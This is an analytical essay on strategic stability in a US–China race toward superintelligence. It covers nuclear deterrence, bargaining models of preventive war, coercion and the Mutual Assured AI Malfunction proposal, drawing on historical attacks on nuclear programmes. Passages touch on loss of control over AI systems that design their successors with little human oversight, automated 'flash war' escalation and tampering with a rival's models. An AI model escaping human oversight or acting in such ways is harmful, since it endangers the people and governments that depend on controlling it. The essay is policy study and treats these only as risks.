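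An attacker would still be very uncertain about China's forces. China's DF-26 missile can reach American bases in the Pacific but not the American mainland. *Chinese nuclear forces, 2026* (2026), a table in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, lists 300 DF-26 launchers but only 100 nuclear warheads for them. An attacker who could not tell which launchers had a nuclear mission would have to attack all 300. Outside analysts also do not know how many new missile silos China will fill.

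The American deterrent relies more on submarines. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation counts 14 missile submarines, eight of which operate from one base in Washington state. That is a small number of targets, as the table of probabilities suggests, and some are always in port. If submarines at sea could be tracked, more than half of America's deployed warheads would be vulnerable. But China would also have to destroy 400 land-based missiles. Aiming two warheads at each silo would take 800, more than China has, and better software would not increase its stockpile.

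According to Breaking Defense (2025), SIPRI thought China could have as many intercontinental missiles as the United States or Russia by the end of the decade, and projected that it would have at most 1,500 warheads by 2035. If superior AI arrived in the late 2020s, China's force would be closer to today's than to the one projected for 2035.

### Can anyone set limits on superintelligence?

All these replies assume that there are some things a superior AI cannot do. Fearon defends that assumption by comparing the opposite view to Calvinball, a comic-strip game whose players make up the rules as they go, because someone can always imagine an AI that overcomes a given countermeasure. He says that policy analysis becomes impossible if it must consider every capability physics allows. In that case, he argues, the only rational course would be to destroy all AI research everywhere, and racing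 to build such a system would make little sense because nobody could trust even their own government with it.

He proposes instead that AI cannot break the laws of physics, predict a private coin toss or exactly forecast events that depend on countless hidden interactions. It also cannot make thousands of people and organisations change their work overnight.

Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, argue that a threat can be hard to conceive of without being improbable. Viruses were hard to conceive of before modern medicine, yet biological warfare became a real danger. They quote Daniel Deudney and Devanshu Singh's claim that a superintelligence "would have the powers that humans have traditionally ascribed to gods and God". People speculating about whether it could disarm a nuclear power might be like gorillas wondering how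 humans could defeat them.

The gorilla comparison is a good reason to doubt any guarantee that nuclear deterrence will survive. Fearon first calls an end to deterrence unlikely but concludes that AGI will not cause it, which is more than his arguments establish. The comparison does not support Aschenbrenner's forecast either, because if humans cannot foresee what a superintelligence could do, they cannot know that a lead of two years, or two months, would be enough to disarm China. Fearon's bounds are more persuasive for systems somewhat better than people, which any intelligence explosion would presumably produce first.

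### Deterrence ended, rebuilt or doubted

For deterrence to end, the state with superior AI would need to find or disable almost all of its rival's weapons, stop most of the rest, and believe that it could do both. The rival would also have to fail to respond in time. On present evidence this is the least likely outcome, but it cannot be ruled out if the gap in AI becomes extreme, especially if the rival's forces share a single flaw.

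A period of weakness followed by an arms race seems more likely. Fearon accepts that AI could improve the odds of a first strike against today's forces, but he expects the threatened state to respond by protecting its weapons better or building more of them. He warns that this race would also be dangerous. China could respond fastest by taking warheads out of storage, fitting them to missiles and dispersing the launchers. That would make its forces harder to destroy, but it would also raise the risk of an accident, and Washington might mistake it for preparation to attack.

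Leaders could also doubt a deterrent that remained sound. Miles Brundage, another contributor to the volume by Kreps and colleagues, warns that a state may feel an "imperative to strike first" if it thinks a rival is close to neutralising its deterrent. Fearon considers a planned first strike unlikely because few leaders would find the gain worth the risk, and worries more that each side will fear the other's attack during an intense crisis. Rendall and colleagues agree that even unjustified fears could make governments quick to launch.

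The Modern War Institute notes that uncertainty could reduce the temptation to strike. That would depend largely on who was uncertain. An attacker has a reason to wait if it is unsure whether it has found every launcher, but a defender that doubts its launchers would survive has a reason to use them early or to let crews fire without orders from the capital.

A Chinese leader who believed that American AI could cut him off from his forces would have a strong motive to delegate the decision to launch, whether or not the belief was correct. Russia reportedly keeps Perimeter, a semi-automated Soviet system that passes launch authority down if an attack cuts off the leadership. North Korea declared in 2022 that it would launch automatically if an attack endangered its command system. The United States and China have both promised to keep nuclear decisions under human control, but SIPRI reports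 growing uncertainty about how far states are building AI into nuclear command.

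## Coercion and bargaining when the balance of power is shifting

A state that cannot disarm a rival may still try to coerce it by demanding something and threatening harm if the rival refuses. No government has yet openly based such a threat on a lead in AI, so the best guides are bargaining theory and the record of earlier threats, especially from the four years when only the United States had nuclear weapons.

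### What a coercive threat needs

Schelling writes in *The Diplomacy of Violence* that victims change their behaviour because they expect more violence. Harm already done gives them no reason to comply. For coercion to work, the victim must know what the coercer wants and believe that refusal will bring harm and compliance will prevent it.

A demand to stop pursuing superintelligence is much less clear than a demand to withdraw warships by Friday, because a government could cancel its largest training run, carry on with smaller ones and claim to have complied.

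A threat is hardest to make credible when carrying it out would also hurt the coercer. Schelling's *The Art of Commitment* retells a story about an anarchist who walks past the London police with nitroglycerine in his jacket and one hand on the detonator. The explosive protects him only because the police believe he would blow himself up. Few governments could convince a rival that they would accept destruction over a limited demand. AI might make some threats more believable by making them less risky to carry out. A president might be more willing to close a rival's ports by hacking them than by bombing them, since hacking would put no pilots at risk.

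Assurance gets less attention than threats. The political scientist Reid Pauly describes an "assurance dilemma" in which whatever a coercer does to make its threat stronger and more believable also makes the target doubt that compliance will bring safety. *Damned If They Do, Damned If They Don't* (Pauly 2024) illustrates this with the bargaining over Iran's nuclear programme. *The Art of Coercion*, Brown University's summary of his later book, says that strong states get their way only about a third of the time.

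A lead in AI would probably make this dilemma worse. If the United States demanded that China shut down its largest data centres, complying would leave China less able to resist the next demand. A larger American lead would make the threat more frightening, but it would also give Beijing less reason to trust a promise that the demands would stop.

### Why states fight when a bargain would cost less

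Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, asked why states ever fight, given that war destroys part of what they are fighting over. Suppose state A has a 60 per cent chance of winning the whole stake in a war that would cost each side 10 per cent of it. A can expect 50 per cent of the stake from fighting, and B can expect 30 per cent. Any peaceful division that gives A between 50 and 70 per cent therefore leaves both better off than a war would. Leaders who are irrational, or who leave the costs of war to their soldiers, may fight anyway, but Fearon wanted to know what could prevent a bargain even between rational governments acting for their countries.

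One obstacle to agreement is private information. Leaders know more about their own forces and resolve than their rivals do, and have reason to exaggerate both to get better terms. A rival that cannot distinguish a bluff from a warning may offer too little.

Another reason bargaining can fail is the commitment problem. Both governments may prefer a deal to war and agree about who is stronger, yet know that one of them will later have a reason to break the deal and that no world government exists to enforce it.

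Fearon also considered indivisible stakes, such as which prince sits on a throne, but found them a less convincing explanation for war because governments can usually add money or concessions on other issues. Powell (2006) argues in *War as a Commitment Problem* that two states could settle even an indivisible dispute by a lottery that gave each the same chance of winning as a war would, without the destruction. They don't do this because the loser could refuse the result and fight anyway.

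Sole control of superintelligence looks indivisible in this sense. Two governments could agree to share the benefits, but the one that controlled the superintelligence might later be strong enough to stop sharing, and the other would know this before signing.

### The choice facing a declining state

A simple model shows when an expected loss of power makes war attractive. Two states dispute a stake worth 1, and one expects its military position to decline. If that state attacks now, it has a chance p1 of winning the whole stake and loses c from the fighting whether or not it wins, so the expected value of war is p1 − c.

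If it keeps the peace, the most the rising state can do is let it have the whole stake until power shifts. This is worth 1 − d, where d is the weight the declining state gives to everything that happens afterwards. Once power has shifted, the rising state will offer just enough to prevent a war. If the declining state's chance of winning is then p2, that offer is p2 − c, or nothing if a war would be worth less than nothing. The declining state therefore attacks if

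p1 − c > (1 − d) + d × max(p2 − c, 0)

If d = 0.9, p1 = 0.5 and c = 0.2, war now is worth 0.3 to the declining state, and it attacks if it expects its chance of winning to fall below 0.42. If c rises to 0.45, war now is worth only 0.05. Even the worst possible peace is worth 0.1, so the state does not attack, however far it expects its chance of winning to fall. A serious risk of nuclear war can raise c in this way.

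The result also depends on who sets the terms after power has shifted. In the model above, as in Fearon's, the rising state does. In Powell's version the declining state makes the later offers, so it keeps everything the two sides save by avoiding war. A declining state attacks if its later chance of winning would be below the threshold in the table, which again uses d = 0.9 and p1 = 0.5. In Powell's version the cost is the share of the stake that war destroys, whoever wins.

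| Cost of war | Rising state sets later terms | Declining state sets later terms |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.43 | 0.32 |
| 0.20 | 0.42 | 0.17 |
| 0.30 | 0.41 | never attacks |
| 0.45 | never attacks | never attacks |

When the rising state sets the terms, raising the cost of war hardly affects the risk of war until the cost reaches 0.4, where the motive for war disappears. A higher cost makes war less attractive now, but it also lets the rising state offer less later. A rising power could therefore reduce the danger considerably by leaving its rival more of the gains from peace, but it would have to promise this while still weak and honor the promise after gaining power.

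Fearon stresses that the declining state in this model attacks because it fears the peace it will have to accept once its rival is stronger, not because it fears invasion. A Chinese government could therefore have a motive for war even if it were certain that the United States would never attack China. Fearon quotes the historian A. J. P. Taylor's judgement that every war between the great powers from 1848 to 1918 began as a preventive war. The claim is sweeping, but it suggests that the motive is common.

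Powell finds the same mechanism in disputes where the concession itself shifts power. One of his examples is Czechoslovakia in 1938, where whoever gained the territory would be stronger in later bargaining. Computing power is similar, because a country that gave up advanced chips to end a crisis would develop AI more slowly and have less to bargain with in the next one.

### When losing could bring down the regime

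In the model, defeat means only the loss of the stake and the cost of the war. For some governments, it could also mean losing power, or worse. Suppose the fall of the regime would be an extra loss to its leaders equal to half the stake. With c = 0.2, a war with even odds is then worth 0.05 to them instead of 0.3, because they have a 50 per cent chance of suffering the extra loss. Peace is worth at least 0.1, so they do not attack.

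This reverses if they expect a peaceful decline to bring them down as well. If the rival's later power would cost them both the stake and the regime, peace is worth only 0.1 − 0.9 × 0.5, or −0.35. War is then the better gamble even at a cost of 0.45, since it is worth −0.2. A high cost of war is therefore reassuring only if the declining government expects to survive the peace. The Chinese leader in *AI 2027* believes American AI could soon bring down his government, so by this arithmetic he would have a reason to take risks he would not take for territory alone.

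An American promise not to seek regime change in Beijing would address this fear directly, but it would face the usual commitment problem. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Michael Mazarr of RAND proposes a broader approach of mutual restraint, assurance and greater resilience as an alternative to threats of preventive war. Resilience has an advantage over a promise because a state can strengthen its own networks and institutions without trusting anyone.

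### A model of the race to AGI

Governments might also try to slow each other down without going to war. The RAND paper *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) models the race between the United States and China as a series of games. The simplest is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each country does better by refusing to cooperate whatever the other does, though both would be better off if they both cooperated. Cooperation gives the highest economic growth, but in equilibrium each country sabotages the other.

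Root then adds repeated rounds of play, the option of a pre-emptive strike and "wonder weapons" that might follow from an AGI breakthrough, and finds that each makes the competition worse. The finding on repeated play is surprising, since the chance to punish cheating in the next round often helps rivals cooperate. Fearon gives one reason why it might not. He describes two gunslingers who both prefer peace to a duel, but who would each most like to shoot the other in the back. The victim would be dead and so unable to retaliate in the next round. Similarly, if one side thinks a breakthrough could put it permanently at the other's mercy, the prospect of future rounds does little to reassure it.

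In the final version, Root adds shared dangers such as misuse, loss of control and the spread of dangerous technology, and finds that these could create conditions for cooperation. An example with invented payoffs shows how. Suppose each side gets 3 if both hold back and 2 if both sabotage, while a lone saboteur gets 4 and its victim 1. Each side then does better by sabotaging, whatever the other does. Now suppose that sabotage by either side also creates a danger that lowers both sides' payoffs by 2. A lone saboteur then gets only 2, so holding back is the best reply to a rival who holds back. But if the rival sabotages, sabotaging too is still better, because it gives 0 and holding back gives −1. Shared danger therefore makes cooperation possible but not certain, because each government still needs to believe that the other will hold back.

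Games of this kind are useful for checking whether a conclusion follows from its assumptions, but they cannot show that Washington and Beijing have these payoffs. A government that thought sabotage would probably fail, or would lead to war, would have different payoffs.

### Strength that is hard to show

Both governments have so far agreed about who is stronger, but they may well disagree about AI. Suppose the United States thinks it has a 70 per cent chance of winning a war and China thinks its own chance is 60 per cent. If each side's losses from war would equal 10 per cent of the stake's value, the United States will insist on at least 60 per cent of the stake and China on at least 50 per cent, so no division can satisfy both. If the losses would equal 20 per cent each, the minimum demands fall to 50 and 40 per cent, and a bargain is possible. Overconfidence leads to war only when the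 two estimates add up to more than 100 per cent by a larger margin than the two sides' combined losses as a share of the stake.

AI gives both sides many chances to be overconfident. Rendall and colleagues point out that AI "escapes easy counting", unlike aircraft or missiles, and that tests of its abilities are often inaccurate. A government could also enter a confrontation without knowing that its rival had already broken into its networks. Both could then expect to win, the government because of its visible forces and the rival because of its hidden access.

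Slantchev, who models how states use military moves to signal their intentions, notes that threats generally carry little weight without some show of force. The stronger side therefore has reason to prove its strength, but demonstrating some capabilities can help the enemy counter them. A navy can sail a carrier past a rival's coast and still have the carrier afterwards, while a hacker who reveals a flaw in an enemy's radar network shows the enemy what to repair.

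Japan faced a similar choice before its war with Russia in 1904. According to Fearon, many Russians had a low opinion of the Japanese army, and Japan's leaders were willing to compromise if Russia would. Announcing that their forces were good would have convinced nobody. Explaining how they planned to win might have been more persuasive, but it would have made winning less likely. Japan's leaders kept their plans secret, and the war began with a surprise attack on the Russian fleet.

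An AI lead could ease this problem if it supplied many secret weapons instead of one. In *Conceal or Reveal?* (2020), a study of secret military capabilities in the Cold War, Brendan Rittenhouse Green and Austin Long argue that a state's decision to reveal a capability depends on whether it has substitutes and how well the rival could respond. A government whose AI had found 50 ways into a rival's power grid could use one to black out a small town and still hold 49 in reserve. But the blackout would not prove that the other 49 existed, and the rival would start looking for them with its own AI.

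Test scores would be safer to publish because they contain no information about particular targets, but this also makes them less frightening. A foreign ministry that learned a rival's AI had set a record score in mathematics would still not know whether its own radars would work in a war.

If announcements and demonstrations both fail to convince others of a state's strength, it may resort to fighting. Fearon notes that a rising state may seek an armed conflict to show that it is stronger than others realise. A government with a real but invisible lead in AI might therefore be more dangerous than one with a visible lead, because its threats would be less likely to work and it might feel it had to carry them out.

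### Is a slow transition or a fast one more dangerous?

In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Sarah Kreps and Miles Brundage draw opposite conclusions about how fast AI should progress. Kreps, a political scientist, thinks the greatest danger is a long period in which AGI seems to be coming but nobody knows how close anyone is. She expects full AGI to take 15 to 30 years. Until then, progress would be hidden in datasets, code and private data centres, and each government would tend to assume the worst about the other. She compares this to the period from 1945 to 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union poorly understood each other's capabilities and limits and had repeated crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba.

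Kreps argues that a faster transition could be safer if governments could see it happening, even without complete openness, through signals such as published evaluations and estimates of the computing power each side is using. She also hopes that AGI would help by simulating crises and showing leaders how a rival might interpret a move. Two governments that used similar simulations might at least agree about which moves were dangerous.

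Brundage, formerly a policy researcher at OpenAI, thinks the danger is speed. He predicts that by the end of 2027 computers will do almost every economically valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people. Companies and governments in a hurry skip safety and security work. Leaders also need time to learn how to avoid war with a new technology. The Cold War powers had years to develop the idea of mutual assured destruction, hold talks between their militaries and agree on confidence-building measures, whereas the strategic position in AI could change within weeks or months.

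He also fears a "flash war", in which automated systems on both sides respond to each other so quickly that fighting escalates before people can intervene. Bargaining theory does not cover this case well, because it assumes governments choose to fight.

Parts of Brundage's timetable look too fast. He expected AI to be superhuman in almost all aspects of coding by the end of 2025, but OpenAI's figures for October 2026 show that its agents were still weak at some kinds of coding. His argument about speed does not depend on those dates, though it would be less urgent if the change came later.

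Kreps and Brundage mostly worry about different obstacles to a bargain. Uncertainty worsens the problem of private information, which supports Kreps, while speed worsens the commitment problem, which supports Brundage. In the worked example, a faster shift leaves the rising state less time to make concessions, so it raises d, the weight the declining state puts on the period after the shift. With p1 = 0.5 and c = 0.2, a declining state with d = 0.99 attacks even if it expects its chance of winning to fall only to 48 per cent. With d = 0.7, it never attacks. Powell likewise concludes, more generally, that bargaining breaks down when the change in power from one period to the next is larger than the gains from peace that the two sides have to divide.

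On this reasoning, the safest transition would be slow and visible, and the most dangerous would be fast and hidden. Kreps compares a fast, visible transition with a slow, hidden one, and these are much closer in risk. Her comparison may also be unrealistic, because the pressures that make companies and governments hurry also give them reasons to hide what they are doing. A race as fast as she favors would therefore probably be less open than her argument requires. Anthropic redacted key evidence from METR's report even though it was not preparing for a war.

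### What the American nuclear monopoly won

From August 1945 to August 1949 the United States was the only country with nuclear weapons. If a lead in a decisive technology easily produced obedience, other countries should have obeyed the United States during those years.

The years of American atomic monopoly, from 1945 to 1949, show rather little successful coercion. The Soviet Union tightened its hold on Eastern Europe, and Communists took power in Czechoslovakia in February 1948. That June, Soviet forces closed the land routes to West Berlin. The United States sent B-29 bombers to Britain but did not openly threaten to use the bomb, and it supplied the city by air for almost a year. Moscow also rejected the Baruch Plan, an American proposal for international control of atomic energy, under which the Soviet Union would have had to give up its own programme first and trust the United States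 to disarm once the controls were working.

Iran is the best candidate for a case of successful coercion under the American atomic monopoly. Soviet troops stayed there past an agreed deadline in 1946, then left under pressure from the United States and the United Nations. Harry Truman later claimed to have sent Stalin an ultimatum, but historians have found no record of one. The monopoly may have achieved more as a deterrent. Soviet forces never shot down the aircraft supplying Berlin or attacked Western Europe, though nobody can be sure that the bomb was the reason.

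The American nuclear lead was smaller in practice than it looked. David Alan Rosenberg's *The Origins of Overkill* (1983) found that the United States had about 50 bombs in mid-1948, all unassembled, and that a team of 39 men needed more than two days to assemble one. Only about 30 aircraft could carry them. Meanwhile, the Soviet army could probably have overrun much of Western Europe. A future government with an advanced AI laboratory but few fielded weapons could be in a similar position.

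The American nuclear monopoly is also a test case for the theory of preventive war. American leaders knew the monopoly would end, which gave them a motive to attack first, and some public figures urged them to do so, but Truman did not. Marc Trachtenberg's *History and Strategy* (1991) shows that senior officials took the idea more seriously after the Soviet nuclear test, when they feared losing their remaining advantage, but they did not act on it either.

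This restraint is consistent with the model, since a war would have been extremely destructive and the United States expected to remain strong in other ways after losing its monopoly. American leaders may also have held back because they thought an unprovoked attack was wrong, a motive the model leaves out. American intelligence also misjudged Soviet progress, considering mid-1953 the most likely date for a Soviet bomb, almost four years after the actual test. A government that makes so large an error may miss the moment when the theory predicts it would attack.

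### The record of nuclear threats

In *Crisis Bargaining and Nuclear Blackmail* (2013), Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann examined more than 200 military threats from 1918 to 2001 in which one state tried to make another change its behaviour. Nuclear states succeeded about a fifth of the time, and states without nuclear weapons about a third of the time. After adjusting for other differences, Sechser and Fuhrmann found no sign that nuclear weapons made such threats more effective.

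Their explanation is that a compellent threat is more likely to succeed if the coercer could simply take what it demands, or could carry out the threat without much harm to itself. Nuclear weapons do poorly on both counts, because they are poor tools for seizing territory and a state that used them over a limited dispute would make enemies everywhere.

The political scientist Matthew Kroenig disagrees. In *Nuclear Superiority and the Balance of Resolve* (2013), he studied 20 crises between nuclear-armed states and found that the side with more warheads was more likely to get its way. The two results are partly compatible, since Sechser and Fuhrmann compare nuclear states with all others, while Kroenig compares larger arsenals with smaller ones. But Kroenig's sample is small, and several of the crises were part of the same dispute, such as the one between India and Pakistan. The states with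 more warheads often had other advantages too.

Neither dataset can fully capture cases in which a weak state gives way as soon as a nuclear power shows displeasure, because no one makes an explicit threat. The recorded cases are therefore the difficult ones. Sechser and Fuhrmann tried to correct for this and still found no nuclear advantage, but some doubt remains because the correction depends on assumptions about unrecorded cases.

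The Cuban missile crisis of 1962 is the most often cited example of successful coercion. The United States had many more nuclear weapons than the Soviet Union, but it also had overwhelming naval and air forces close to Cuba. It made a clear demand that the Soviet missiles leave the island, promised not to invade if they did, and secretly agreed to remove its own missiles from Turkey. Because the case satisfies all of Schelling's requirements, it cannot show how much nuclear superiority contributed on its own.

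Sechser and Fuhrmann's findings suggest that a frightening new technology does not produce obedience by itself. But their explanation implies that AI could be a better tool of coercion than nuclear weapons. A state whose AI let it disable a rival's fleet or occupy disputed territory could take what it wanted and carry out its threats with little harm to itself. Its threats would then be more believable than American threats in 1948, provided the rival could see the advantage and did not expect nuclear war to follow.

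## Attack and sabotage to stop a rival's AI programme

In the bargaining model, a declining state chooses between war now and worse terms later. If the decline would come from a rival's AI programme, the state might instead be able to damage that programme before it yields much power. The state could lose far less this way than in a war, and if the attack worked, the decline might never happen.

### Preventive and pre-emptive attacks

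A preventive attack, such as bombing a factory that builds bombers, aims to stop a threat from developing. A pre-emptive attack, such as bombing an airfield where crews are loading bombers for a raid, aims to hit an enemy who is about to strike. In his chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Karl Mueller of RAND notes that pre-emptive war may be legal but preventive war usually isn't.

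An attack on an AI laboratory would nearly always be preventive, because training a model is not an attack on anyone. Mueller's definition covers cyberattacks, sabotage and assassination as well as air strikes. Possible targets include data centres, power supplies, the models themselves and the people who build them. He thinks an attack is most likely if a rival seems about to win the race. A state that already had AGI might also attack to stop others from catching up, and Mueller cites a 2025 working paper by his RAND colleagues Zachary Burdette and Hiwot Demelash on this possibility.

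### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue that no great power would let a rival gain sole control of superintelligence. A rival that kept control of the system would have other states at its mercy, and one that lost control would endanger everyone. Threatened states would therefore sabotage the project, and governments expecting this would not dare to race. They call the arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. They think MAIM already describes the position of the AI powers because sabotage is so easy.

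Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang's ladder of escalation begins with spying and covert sabotage, then moves to open cyberattacks and physical strikes on data centres. Delaney adds the assassination of researchers and, at the top, nuclear strikes, which he considers much less likely than the lower steps. To keep the arrangement stable, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang want governments to say which projects they would treat as threats and how they would respond. They also want some form of inspection, and data centres built far from cities so that a strike would kill fewer people.

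Mazarr thinks the comparison with the Cold War is backwards. Nuclear deterrence held because neither side could destroy the other's forces in a first strike, whereas MAIM requires both sides to be able and willing to strike first. A state with secure nuclear forces can wait until an enemy attacks and still retaliate, but a state relying on MAIM has to act before its rival's AI is finished or lose its means of deterrence.

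### Seeing the danger in time

*Refining MAIM* (2025), published by the non-profit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), compares the proposal with an earlier one by MIRI's co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky. In 2023 he called for an international moratorium on advanced AI, enforced if necessary by air strikes on rogue data centres. *Refining MAIM* explains that such plans assume outsiders can detect a dangerous level of progress and stop it before something worse follows.

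The AI powers may be unable to watch each other well enough. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that reliable observation is harder than the inventors of MAIM acknowledge. Delaney is more optimistic. He thinks American companies probably can't keep their work secret from Chinese spies, and an intelligence explosion would probably last long enough to be noticed. But he accepts that a sudden algorithmic breakthrough could surprise Beijing.

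Even with good access to an AI company, a rival state might be unable to tell an intelligence explosion from a year of good but ordinary progress. METR worked inside Anthropic but could give only a wide range for how much the company's progress had sped up. A foreign intelligence service might steal documents that METR never saw, but it would still have to interpret them.

False alarms would be common if real bids for sole control were rare. Suppose a rival makes a bid in 5 per cent of years, and an intelligence service detects 90 per cent of bids but raises a false alarm in 10 per cent of the other years. Only about a third of its alarms would be correct, so a government that attacked at every alarm would usually attack a rival that had not made a bid. *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025) assessed the proposal for RAND, and Mazarr's later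 essay repeats its warning of "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

### Expecting to be disempowered

The threatened state must also believe that the rival's success would be a disaster. *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, a critique by Wildeford and Delaney, lists the claim that superintelligence leads to world domination as the first of MAIM's four main points. A Chinese leader who trusted his nuclear forces to protect the country might not believe this claim. Delaney, however, estimates a chance of about 70 per cent that Beijing would expect to be almost completely disempowered.

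A government might also think it could keep up. Mueller suggests that China could let the Americans build AGI first, copy what it could, and then try to use the technology better than they do. Sabotage would then damage the research that China hoped to copy.

The danger that a state will lose control of its AI gives other states a motive for sabotage, regardless of who wins. Hendrycks and Adam Khoja reply to critics in AI Frontiers' *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that even allies would have reason to fear a state that let AI systems design their successors with little human oversight. Delaney, Wildeford and MIRI's David Abecassis doubt that governments have enough foresight to consider drastic action, but Hendrycks and Khoja expect national security officials to understand the stakes. Mazarr expects superintelligence to arrive in many small steps and at different times in different fields.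 No single advance would then seem worth a war, although leaders who expected a sudden leap might still act on that belief.

### Buying enough delay

Sabotage has to delay the leader long enough to matter, which Delaney takes to be six months. Epoch AI estimates that China lags behind the United States by seven months on average. If capability doubled every four months, the United States would have a capability advantage of about 3.4 to 1. A six-month delay to American work would reduce that to 1.2 to 1 if Chinese work continued at the same pace.

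A delay of more than seven months would put China ahead, giving Washington the same motive for sabotage. MAIM can therefore produce a lasting pause only if the saboteur slows down too. Delaney thinks a government frightened enough to attack would probably accept limits on its own AI in return for limits on its rival's. Each side would still need a way to check that the other was complying.

How long a delay lasts depends on what the attacker damages. A company might restart an interrupted training run within days or weeks, but a destroyed data centre could take years to replace. Mazarr says that neither the United States nor China could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Delaney replies that computing power is still highly concentrated and fairly easy to damage, though the United States could in time move work underground or spread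 it among many sites. China might also reduce the American lead without destroying anything. If it tampered with an American model, or merely claimed to have done so, the US armed forces might stop trusting the model.

### Accepting the retaliation

Mueller doubts that a threat to retaliate against the attacker's own AI programme would be enough to deter an attack. A state that is losing the race might gladly sacrifice its weaker programme to cripple a stronger one. To deter such a state, the leader would have to threaten something worse, and might then have trouble convincing the attacker that it would carry out the threat.

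The consequences of an attack also depend on whether the victim could identify the attacker. No country could bomb American data centres anonymously, but a cyberattack might be easier to deny. Mueller points out that attacks small enough to hide may also do less damage. An attacker might therefore have no way to delay a rival's programme for long enough without risking war.

A government can keep trying inexpensive attacks even if each will probably fail. If each attempt had a 10 per cent chance of causing a serious delay and a 5 per cent chance of exposure, ten independent attempts would have a 65 per cent chance of causing at least one serious delay and a 40 per cent chance of at least one exposure. The victim would then be responding to a campaign of sabotage, even if each attack was minor.

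### Knowing where the line is

A threat can deter a race only if the other side knows about it and has some idea of what would trigger it. AI development has no obvious threshold that could serve as the trigger. Delaney describes how the United States could expand its data centres and training runs gradually, so that no single step seemed to justify an attack. He also gives two reasons why a vague threat might work. First, uncertainty can make a country more cautious, as it does Russia, which doesn't know exactly which incursion would lead a NATO country to shoot down its aircraft. Second, China could start with minor sabotage to show that it was serious.

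Covert sabotage makes a poor warning because the victim may not recognise it. If engineers blame a failed training run on faulty equipment, the president won't learn from it that China objects to the project. To make the warning clear, the attacker might have to reveal what it had done, which would invite retaliation and help the victim repair its defences. Sabotage can also become routine without deterring anyone, as it does in Root's model of the race.

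Delaney estimates a 60 per cent chance that a China expecting to be disempowered would take action that delayed American AI by at least six months, and a 60 per cent chance that the United States would then back down. Multiplying these by his 70 per cent estimate that China would fear disempowerment gives about a 25 per cent chance that events would unfold as MAIM describes. Raising or lowering all three estimates by ten percentage points gives a range of 15 to 39 per cent. The estimates are one analyst's judgement, but they show that MAIM can be improbable overall even if each step is more likely than not.

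Multiplying only the first two estimates gives a 42 per cent chance that China would cause a serious delay. On these figures, there is a 25 per cent chance that China would do this and the United States would back down, and a 17 per cent chance that China would do it and the United States would refuse. Delaney notes that the estimates affect one another, since China would be less likely to attack if it expected a violent response.

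### What happened to earlier nuclear programmes

Attacks on nuclear programmes are the closest precedent. In June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Iraq's Osirak reactor near Baghdad before it began operating. Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer argues in *Revisiting Osirak* (2011) that the reactor was poorly suited to making bombs, and that the attack led Saddam Hussein to start a secret weapons programme with much stronger political support.

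In September 2007, Israel destroyed a reactor that Syria was building with North Korean help. Israel did not publicly admit the attack until 2018, and Syria denied that the building had been a reactor. This secrecy made it easier for Syria not to retaliate, and Syria never rebuilt the reactor. The strike is probably the clearest success among attacks on nuclear programmes, but Syria was weak and had only one reactor.

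Iran's nuclear programme had several sites and many trained scientists. The Stuxnet computer worm, widely attributed to the United States and Israel, damaged about a thousand of its centrifuges, but Iran replaced them and went on to enrich more uranium. In June 2025 Israel and then the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites, and Israel killed several leading scientists. The Pentagon estimated that the attacks had set the programme back one to two years, while a leaked early intelligence assessment put the delay at only a few months. Iran fired missiles at Israel and at an American base in Qatar, and eight months later the United States was at war with Iran again.

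The United States decided against attacking two stronger countries, the Soviet Union and China. Truman chose not to attack the Soviet Union while the United States had a nuclear monopoly. In 1963, the Kennedy administration asked Soviet leaders whether they might cooperate against China's nuclear programme, but found them uninterested. *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"* (William Burr and Jeffrey Richelson, 2000) describes how Lyndon Johnson's senior advisers decided in September 1964, a month before China's first nuclear test, that they would rather let the test happen than attack without provocation.

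A State Department study had concluded that a Chinese bomb would not change the balance of power enough to justify the risks of an attack. But Johnson's advisers agreed to look closely at striking Chinese nuclear sites if war with China began for some other reason. Delaney similarly argues that an attack on American AI data centres would seem less extreme if fighting had already started over Taiwan than in peacetime.

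These cases suggest that attackers prefer weak targets with few sites, and that the delay they cause is often temporary. A delay of one or two years did not settle the dispute over Iran's nuclear programme, but it could matter more in AI, where it would be roughly two to three times as long as China's present lag.

### When the target is commercial and its owner has nuclear weapons

None of the countries in these successful attacks had nuclear weapons, but China and the United States both do. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine either going to war to stop the other from doing something that looks harmless. They don't rule it out, because the United States accepted a risk of nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba, and a leader might do the same if a rival's AI were clearly undergoing an intelligence explosion.

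Nuclear weapons probably offer less protection against minor sabotage. Mueller is certain that some attacks would be too limited or ambiguous to bring much risk of a nuclear response. But neither side would know exactly where the threshold lay, so a government might cross it without realising.

Iraq, Syria and Iran had signed the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, so an attacker could at least claim to be acting against a forbidden weapons programme. No comparable treaty prohibits a company from training a powerful model. A data centre used for training might also run banking software or serve hospitals, so an attack on it could harm many people outside the race. Delaney warns that the victim might see such an attack as more serious than the attacker intended, because AI is closely tied to the country's economic and military power.

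Mueller thinks the American AI industry is already large and varied enough to be hard to cripple, but its private owners may resist security measures that slow them down. China's programme is under more central control, which could make protective measures easier to impose, and its dozens of strong laboratories would make it hard to cripple too.

RAND's researchers generally consider a major war over AI possible but unlikely. *Six Ways AI Could Cause the Next Big War, and Why It Probably Won't*, a 2025 article by Burdette, Mueller and two colleagues, reaches this conclusion. In his own chapter, Mueller argues that AI would have to give leaders a new reason to use force and that deterrence would then have to fail. Deterrence usually works, since war between states is rare even though hostility is common. He sees no reason for it to work less well over AI, unless leaders believe that AI makes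 the world much more dangerous. That is a large exception, because MAIM assumes leaders hold this belief. Mueller worries more about small attacks, which seem safer and cheaper but could grow into a war.

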